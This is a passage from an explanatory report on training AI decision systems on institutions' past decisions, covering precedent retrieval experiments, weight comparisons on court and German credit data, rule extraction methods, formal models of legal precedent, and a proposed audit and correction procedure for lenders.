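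This may explain why showing strong models correct precedents made them agree less often with human judges. The three judges agreed on an answer for 39 of the requests. Without past cases, Sol gave that answer 94.9% of the time. When a keyword search added three past cases with their correct decisions, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 points and that of Opus by 19.7. The policies didn't directly settle most of these requests, so the judges' answers are debatable, but the past cases clearly moved the models away from those answers.

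The search also let errors in past decisions affect new ones. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. On the 39 requests with a human answer, DeepSeek's agreement with that answer fell by 23.9 points. The researchers detected no shift towards the reversed decisions in Opus or Sol.

These numbers probably overstate the effect in an ordinary office. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, and usually showed it three near-copies of the request, which few real stores would contain. When they used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. But the effect was still 25.1 points when the search could choose the best matches from a store without near-copies of the request. Nobody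 has run this test on a store of real files.

Yao and colleagues also cite evidence in favour of showing past decisions. Chen and Zhang found that precedents brought decisions closer to the right answer than general rules did in most of the communities they studied. Precedents may help more where the rules are vague. An institution can test how past decisions affect its own system by running the audit on some doubtful cases, reversing the recorded decisions on the files that the search returns and counting how many answers change.

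### Comparing a model's weights with an institution's

The audit shows that past cases change a model's decisions, but it doesn't show whether the model weighs facts as the institution does. To measure this, Weller and Barkett give a language model the institution's old cases to decide, then use logistic regression to estimate how much weight each fact had in the institution's decisions and in the model's. GRADE, the Texas admissions program, used a similar method, but Weller and Barkett penalise the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without setting any to zero.

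If b is the institution's list of weights and m is the model's, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos θ = (b · m) / (|b| × |m|)

The dot product b · m is the sum, over all the facts, of the two weights multiplied together. The length |b| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The cosine is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if no fact has weight in both lists, and −1 if one list is a negative multiple of the other.

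Suppose a lender gives credit history a weight of 2 and income a weight of 1, while a model does the reverse. The cosine between the two sets of weights is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. So the cosine can be high even when the priorities are reversed, as can the correlation between scores. This is less likely by accident when there are many facts, but a reviewer should still look at the individual weights.

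The first study used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about Article 6, which protects the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini turned each case into 45 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there had been a problem with delay or access to a lawyer. Ten language models then judged the cases.

The cosines ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 were also above 0.82, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to zero. Neither price nor general test scores predicted the order. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5.4-mini, had also extracted the facts, which may matter because any quirks in how it read the cases would be built into the comparison.

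Weller and Barkett next told the models which facts had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. This helped some of the models whose weights had started far from the court's. GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku's to about 0.63. They also showed models how their weights differed from the court's and asked them to correct themselves, but this was less reliable. It helped Haiku, but Grok's cosine fell by 0.35.

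Models whose weights were closer to the court's also agreed with its decisions more often, with a correlation of 0.85. Still, the formula describes the court only roughly. Given one case with a violation and one without, the court's estimated weights rank them correctly about 71% of the time. The rest of the court's reasoning may depend on facts that nobody coded or on combinations of facts that a weighted sum can't express.

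### What the German credit labels record

The second study used a well-known set of 1,000 German loans, each marked "good" or "bad". Five language models classified them, and Weller and Barkett compared the models on a balanced sample of 600. The cosines were between −0.25 and 0.06. Accuracy was between 44% and 54%, about the level of chance, while a simple weighted formula reached 71.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek rated fewer than 10% of borrowers as good, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good.

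The researchers again described the estimated weights to the models. The table shows the average share of weight the models gave to five facts before and after.

| Fact about the borrower | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Length of the loan | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Amount of the loan | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Foreign worker | 0.11 | 0.05 |

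The models gave more weight to ordinary signs of risk but not to the protected traits, which made up 0.16 and 0.13 of the weight estimated from the data. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may be resisting discrimination in the bank's old decisions, although they can't rule out that the models are bad at adopting an arbitrary policy.

The labels in the data record how the loans turned out, not what the bank decided. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data that draws on a report by Grömping, defines "good" as meaning that the borrower complied with the credit contract. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey that also relies on Grömping, explains that the bank had approved all of these loans between 1973 and 1975. Because all 1,000 were approved, the data contain no refusals from which to infer a policy.

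This undermines most of what the study concludes about the bank. The estimated weights show which traits went with repayment among approved borrowers, so a low cosine means that a model predicts repayment badly, not necessarily that it disagrees with the officers. The weights on protected traits don't show prejudice either. If the officers had demanded more of foreign workers, those they approved would have been unusually reliable, and the data would make foreign workers look like better risks. The 70% share of good loans comes from the sampling, because whoever assembled the data deliberately included a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank's files contained. Weller and Barkett told Grok that it was approving too few applicants compared with that 70%, and it then rated 99.5% of applicants as good.

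The older version of the data, which Weller and Barkett cite, also has serious errors in its documentation. The documentation reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. It also labels each borrower as male or female, even though single men share a code with women who were married, divorced or separated. These errors don't affect a formula fitted to the codes, because the formula doesn't use their meanings. But they could badly mislead a language model that reads the codes translated into words, which may be one reason the models did so much worse than the formula.

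In response to the instructions, the models used some ordinary facts but not the protected ones. This finding still partly holds, because it doesn't depend on where the weights came from. However, the instructions may have described the ordinary facts in the table more strongly. Housing and property would make a fairer comparison, since their estimated weights were about as large as that of sex and marital status. If the models had used those facts and still not used sex, the case for deliberate resistance would be stronger.

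### Turning judgments into written principles

Most loan officers would find a list of weights hard to check. Another approach has a language model write principles that would explain the past judgments. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this for data in which people chose the better of two texts. Constitutional AI is a method that gives a model written principles and has it judge by them. The inverse problem is to recover the principles from the judgments.

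In their method, a language model first reads each pair of texts and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software then groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. Next, a language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the software counts how often the principle favors the text that people chose, favors the other text, or is irrelevant. The method discards principles that favor the wrong text more often than the right one or that rarely apply, and keeps a short list of the best.

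Researchers test a list by having a language model use it to judge pairs that weren't used to write it. This is uninformative if the model already agrees with most people, so Findeis and colleagues reversed every judgment in a set of human preferences. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed judgments without principles, and with 66% when given principles learned from 65 pairs. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. These are large improvements, but the model still got about a third of the judgments wrong, so the list is only a rough summary of them. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with the same principles.

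A reviewer can use such a list to find habits that nobody intended. In one dataset, the principle of choosing the answer formatted as a numbered list matched people's choices 73% of the time when it applied. In two others, choosing the overly long answer matched 57% of the time. The reviewer can delete a principle like this, rewrite it, or measure how often it applies. The method can also produce separate lists for different people. Lists for two users improved predictions of each user's choices but didn't transfer well to the other's. A lender could therefore use the method to describe how officers A and B differ.

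Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can match people's choices without having influenced them, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well. Officer A's files show time at an address but not proof of rent, so this method could produce the principle "prefer applicants who have lived at their address for at least three years". It would match 76% of A's decisions, although A never used it. But the lender could show A this sentence, which it could not do with a hidden weight.

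In *RLIE* (2025), a language model proposes written rules and judges whether each one applies to a case, and logistic regression assigns each rule a weight. The paper warns that the rules can still encode biases in the data.

The most detailed test on an institution's own decisions comes from a delivery company. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded two expert auditors as they decided appeals about who was responsible for damaged parcels. A language model turned 476 usable records into written rules. Five language models got an average of 69.2% of the test cases right with the first version of these rules, and 70.3% without any rules.

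The researchers then improved the rules over eight rounds. In each round they sorted the errors by cause: a missing rule, a wrong rule or two rules that conflicted. They kept a fix only if it didn't break cases that had been right before. Some of the missing knowledge was about details of the company's software that an outsider reading the record would have misunderstood. For example, the screen showed who was currently liable for the damage, but the auditor might have changed that a moment earlier. The prefix "C:" in a comment meant that the auditor was granting the appeal.

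Programmers turned the improved rules into ordinary code, which was right in 79.6% of 993 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same rules as written instructions, was right in 69.8%. The comparison isn't clean, because the code also had 22 days of further work. A more important benchmark is approving every appeal, which would have been right 74.6% of the time. On a later set of 1,462 cases, the code scored 77.3% and approving everything scored 76.6%, though the code did identify some of the appeals that deserved rejection. On another set of 139 cases, a language model without the rules scored 82.7% and the code scored 74.1%.

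At the delivery company, people can read and correct each rule, and auditors still review every case. A lender could give its officers a similar list of rules and ask them to mark which they recognise, which they would reject and which apply only to some applicants. The lender would learn something about its aims from their answers that it couldn't learn from the approvals and refusals. It could also test each correction against the old files before the system used it.

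## How courts keep past decisions from binding wrongly, and what other institutions can copy

Courts have drawn standards from past decisions for centuries, and their records have the same faults as a lender's. Judges disagree, the law changes, and some rulings were unjust from the start. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts must still usually follow earlier rulings, so lawyers have had to work out how past decisions can guide later ones without making every mistake permanent.

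### What courts add to a log of decisions

A court usually publishes its reasons along with its decision. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that reasons partly make up for the public's inability to watch officials as they decide. In US administrative law, whether an agency's decision is lawful depends on the reasons the agency gave.

Published opinions also contain more facts than the court needed to reach its decision. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, values this extra detail because later courts can use it to find similarities and differences between cases. A lender that keeps only the items typed into its software loses this detail. Opinions are still incomplete, since judges in the experiments on sympathy and precedent left real influences out of their written reasons.

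Courts are also ranked, and a lower court has to follow a higher one even when its judge thinks the higher court was wrong. Courts usually follow their own earlier rulings too. At the invented lender, officers A and B have equal rank and nobody above them has ruled on thin files, so neither has to follow the other.

Courts and legislatures can limit a past ruling in three other ways. A court can distinguish an earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference in the new one. A court with enough authority can overrule the earlier decision, so that later courts no longer follow it. A legislature can pass a statute that displaces even a long line of cases, unless those cases rest on the constitution.

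Civil-law countries, such as France, traditionally give single rulings less force than common-law countries do. Caputo mentions a doctrine called *jurisprudence constante*, under which precedent gains something like binding force only after a long series of similar decisions. This may suit an office with thousands of routine cases better than the common-law approach, because one careless approval wouldn't bind later decisions. The lender's officers seem to have a settled practice for applicants with long files and steady incomes, 98% of whom they approved, but not for applicants with thin files.

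### How one loan can constrain the next

The philosopher Horty (2025) has developed a precise account of precedent called the reason model. It describes each past case by the reasons on both sides, the outcome, and the reason the decider gave for that outcome. The decision shows that the decider ranked this reason above all the reasons on the losing side.

Suppose the lender has one past case. The applicant had a steady job, which favours approval, and a thin file, which favours refusal. The officer approved the loan because of the steady job, which gives the ranking

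thin file < steady job

The next applicant also has a steady job and a thin file, and no other factors are relevant. Refusing this person because of the thin file would reverse the ranking, so the officer must approve the application.

A third applicant has a steady job, a thin file and a recent default. No past case compares a steady job with a default, so the officer may distinguish the first case and refuse, or may approve. But an officer who refuses has to cite the default, with or without the thin file, because a thin file alone has already lost to a steady job. If the officer cites only the default, the ranking becomes

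thin file < steady job < recent default

Officers must then refuse anyone whose only relevant features are a steady job and a recent default, although no such person has applied before.

In general, suppose X is the set of all the reasons in a case and r is the reason the decider gave. The decision ranks a set of reasons U for the losing side below a set V for the winning side whenever

U ⊆ X and r ⊆ V

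The first condition means that every reason in U was present in the case. The second means that V includes at least the reason the decider relied on. So a steady job and a guarantor together also outrank a thin file.

The stated reason affects how many later cases a decision governs. Suppose the first applicant had savings as well as a steady job, and a later applicant has a thin file and a steady job but no savings. Under the reason model, the later applicant must get a loan because the officer had said that the job was enough. A simpler approach, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls the result model, ignores the stated reason and requires the same outcome only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. Under that model, the first decision doesn't entitle the later applicant to a loan. A log without reasons can support only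 the result model's weaker constraint.

Lawyers more often describe precedent in terms of rules. On that view, the first approval created the rule "approve applicants with a steady job", and later officers may adjust it. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a later court may only narrow the rule, and the narrower rule must still give the original result in the original case. An officer could add "unless they have recently defaulted", but not "if they also have a long file", because the first borrower had a thin file.

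*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, an earlier paper by Horty, shows that two models of precedent that look different are equivalent, and argues that courts build a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time. That is close to what a builder hopes to find in a decision record. But before the model can be used, someone has to list the relevant reasons and say which side each one favours, and people can disagree even about that, as the Plymouth doctors did about smoking.

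### When past decisions contradict each other

Now suppose the record also contains an old case in which the officer refused an applicant with a steady job because of a thin file. Each reason now outranks the other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* shows, with a contradictory set of trade-secret cases, that the result model can then require a court to decide a new case for both sides. The original reason model assumes that the record is consistent. If the lender applied it anyway, the model would forbid every decision, even on applicants who had nothing in common with these two, because no new decision could make the record consistent again.

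Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a solution that Horty had suggested. A new decision may repeat an old contradiction but must not add a new one. To check a proposed decision, the lender looks for two kinds of past case:

- A defeater went the other way. The reason now proposed was present in it but lost to a reason that is also present in the new case.
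- A supporter went the same way, for the proposed reason or part of it, and against at least all the opposing reasons in the new case.

The rule forbids a decision that has a defeater and no supporter. The table applies it to three applicants.

| New applicant | Record with only the approval | Record with the approval and the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job, thin file | Must approve | May do either |
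| Steady job, thin file, recent default | May do either | Must refuse |
| Steady job, thin file, guarantor | Must approve | Must approve |

The lender must now refuse the applicant with a default because it has already refused someone with a stronger case. The old approval doesn't help this applicant, since the approved borrower had no default. The applicant with a guarantor has a stronger case than the approved borrower, and the old refusal doesn't count against them because the refused applicant had no guarantor.

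Canavotto proves that the rule never requires both outcomes and always permits at least one. The rule is also practical to compute. With ten possible reasons on each side, there are over a million ways to set one group of reasons against another, but checking a proposed approval against the lender's 1,000 past cases would take at most 1,600 comparisons.

The rule's advantages come with significant drawbacks. Two applicants who each have a steady job and a thin file can get different answers, which is what precedent is supposed to prevent. A careless decision also counts as much as a careful one. In the table, a single bad refusal takes away the officers' freedom to lend to someone with a recent default.

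Where the rule permits either outcome, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. Suppose all 500 of the lender's thin files had contained the same reasons on both sides. The 300 refusals would then outweigh the 200 approvals, and the lender would refuse every such applicant, as the pooled model did. Canavotto leaves open what to do when one decision has fewer defeaters but also fewer supporters.

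Courts give more weight to a ruling's rank and date than to such counts. *Rule based Classifier Models* shows by example how a formal model could use both rank and date. Applicants also need an explanation of the result, and *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (2025) extends an existing explanation method to contradictory records.

### Learning values from the law

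Some researchers want AI systems to learn from the law both what people value and how to handle precedents. John Nay, who works on law and AI, argued for this in detail in 2022. Nobody can list in advance everything an AI system should or shouldn't do. Legislators and contract drafters have the same difficulty, so they use broad standards such as "reasonable" and leave courts to apply them.

For example, investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. Nay suggested turning rulings and official guidance on this duty into training examples, in effect a decision record labeled by courts and regulators. Each example would describe a situation, the available choices, what the adviser did, and whether that broke the duty. Developers could then test an AI system on new situations, much as regulators examine advisers before licensing them.

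Nay prefers law to an ethical theory mainly because democracies have an accepted procedure for making and revising laws. Kolt and colleagues also stress the legitimacy this gives law, but they treat law as a minimum standard that other methods should supplement.

Caputo compares judges with AI models more directly. Both extend patterns in past material to a new case, and when several answers fit the past equally well, they need another basis for choosing. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should choose the answer that shows the law as a whole in its best moral light. Caputo likens this to the use of written principles in Constitutional AI.

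The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more weight on comparing concrete cases, partly because people can often agree on a result without agreeing on the reason. Caputo sees a parallel in methods that collect people's decisions on many versions of a situation. In a case about online protections, for instance, developers might vary only the user's age and see where people's answers change.

Principles and cases each supply something the other lacks. A principle such as "be fair" gives little guidance in a particular case, while a set of cases doesn't show which similarities matter. Caputo therefore proposes that members of the public first choose principles and then decide concrete cases that test them. The idea is sensible, but Caputo acknowledges that it needs experiments.

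The comparison between judges and language models is weakest on whether a past decision still holds, which is what matters most for a decision record. A judge can usually find out whether a higher court has overruled a case, but a model's training data may give overruled and valid decisions the same weight. Another difference, Caputo notes, is that Dworkin's judge rejects any reading of past cases that expresses no plausible principle of justice, while a language model's initial training picks up whatever patterns the text contains.

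An obvious objection to learning values from law is that laws can be unjust. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation, and a system that learned its values from the court's rulings at the time would have learned to accept it. Laws also differ between countries, and many wrongs, including most lies, are legal. Supporters reply that law is imperfect but that no other statement of shared values has comparable public authority. This argument better supports treating law as a minimum than as a full account of what people value. But law fails even as a minimum when it requires injustice rather than just permitting it.

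Critics also object that understanding the law is different from caring about what it protects. A fraudster, for example, may know the law on fraud very well. A highly capable AI system would probably learn the law from ordinary training text, so extra legal data might do little for the harder problem of getting it to act well. Supporters agree that this is hard, but answer that a system also needs to know what people want before it can respect their wishes. Both points seem right, so legal texts are useful evidence about values but don't guarantee good behaviour.

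Kolt and colleagues add that most existing tests measure how well AI systems do legal work, not whether they obey the law while doing other work. The study of Chinese civil judgments found a similar but milder gap, between knowing a rule and applying it. Models that could identify when an older law applied still cited the new one.

If AI systems help to write laws, later systems will learn partly from laws that earlier systems helped write, much as a lender's model can learn from its own past refusals. For this reason, Nay would reserve lawmaking for people.

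### A correction procedure for other institutions

A lender or university has no appeal courts, but it can follow five steps to copy some of what those courts do. The evidence for each step comes from separate studies, and none of them tested the whole procedure.

The lender first marks every file with the policy that governed it, which shows whether a model would be learning from rules that no longer apply. New files need only one extra entry, but for old ones someone has to match application dates to past manuals, if the manuals still exist. The transplant simulations support this step, since splitting the record where priorities seemed to change cut the error by almost three-quarters. Dating files doesn't reveal policy drift, which has no official start date.

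To find drift, the lender draws a random sample of old files and has several people decide each one again under today's policy. The reviewers work separately, without seeing the original decision or one another's answers. The lender should also hide names and birthplaces where it can. Comparing the reviewers' answers with one another shows how much they disagree, as in a noise audit, and comparing their answers with the original decisions shows whether the standard has moved.

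Suppose the lender samples 100 thin files, of which its officers approved 40 and refused 60. It then picks one reviewer's answer at random for each file. (A majority vote could change the approval rate by itself, as the pooled model did.)

| Original decision | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (40) | 36 | 4 |
| Refused (60) | 29 | 31 |

A third of the recorded decisions differ from the reviewers' answers. The reviewers approved 29 files that had been refused and refused 4 that had been approved. Ordinary inconsistency would produce about as many changes in each direction, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. A model trained on the old decisions would therefore be too strict by today's standard.

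This would take 100 hours with three reviewers and 20 minutes per file, as for a full review at the Texas admissions committee. The audits at insurers and the repeated reviews at NeurIPS show that the method measures disagreement well, but there is less evidence that it produces better labels. Reviewers know that no real loan depends on their answers, and they can't interview the applicant. The lender can partly check for missing information by looking at loans officers made but reviewers would have refused. If nearly all those borrowers repaid, the officers may have known something that isn't in the file.

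The third step compares the weights that fit the decisions with the stated policy. The lender fits one set of weights to the old decisions and another to the reviewers' answers, then looks for facts that matter in practice but not in the manual, or the reverse. This can expose proxies, as well as rules that officers ignore. The step mainly requires an analyst's time and, to check for discrimination, sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The Plymouth study supports this step, because the doctors' ratings reflected far fewer facts than they said they had used.

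However, weights can mislead, as the weight on time at an address did for officer A, and a few hundred new decisions will reveal only strong effects. The lender should therefore treat each difference as a question to investigate. To make these questions easier to discuss, it can have a language model write them as principles, or use the reason model to list pairs of past cases that contradict each other.

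An accountable body then accepts or rejects each difference. It might add the weight officers give to rent receipts to the manual, but reject the weight they give to surnames. It should publish its reasons and say which applications each ruling covers. Its members don't need to share a theory of fair lending because, as Sunstein observed, people can often agree about a case for different reasons.

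Only this step can turn a description of what the institution does into a statement of what it endorses, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Finding a fault is useless if nobody with authority acts on it, as the internal review at St George's medical school showed. The step takes senior people's time and exposes the lender to some legal risk, since a written finding that its officers discriminated could help a rejected applicant in court.

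Lastly, the lender needs a way to overrule decisions later. An applicant or officer should be able to challenge a past case, and the body should be able to mark it as overruled without deleting it. This catches mistakes that the sample missed and standards that become outdated. The lender has to pay for appeals, and its decisions become less predictable if it overrules often.

When the lender overrules a past decision, it should also remove that case from the AI system's search or training data. Yao and colleagues found that telling a language model to ignore past decisions isn't enough.

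### Where the procedure fails

The procedure can miss a bias that today's deciders share with earlier ones. Suppose the lender's officers have always distrusted renters, and the manual lists home ownership as a sign of stability. Reviewers would refuse the same renters as before. Because their decisions would match the record and the weights would match the manual, the accountable body would see nothing to correct.

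Hiding information helps only with biases that depend on it. At St George's, assessors who couldn't see an applicant's name or birthplace could not have penalised the applicant directly for either, so reassessing old applications without those details might have exposed the bias. The lender can't hide whether someone rents, because its policy treats that as relevant. It would need evidence from outside the group, such as decisions by reviewers from another institution or the repayment records of renters it had approved at random.

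If the manual doesn't define "sufficient credit history", comparing the weights of officers A and B with it can't show which officer was wrong. The institution would first have to decide what the phrase means. Small offices may have too few similar cases to estimate weights, but their staff can still decide a few old files again and discuss the differences.

The institution may also lack legitimacy. In the US immigration courts, attorneys general have reversed one another on asylum claims based on domestic violence. Recording when each case was decided and deciding some cases again would show which past decisions fit the current rules, but people who think those rules are wrong would still have no reason to accept the result.
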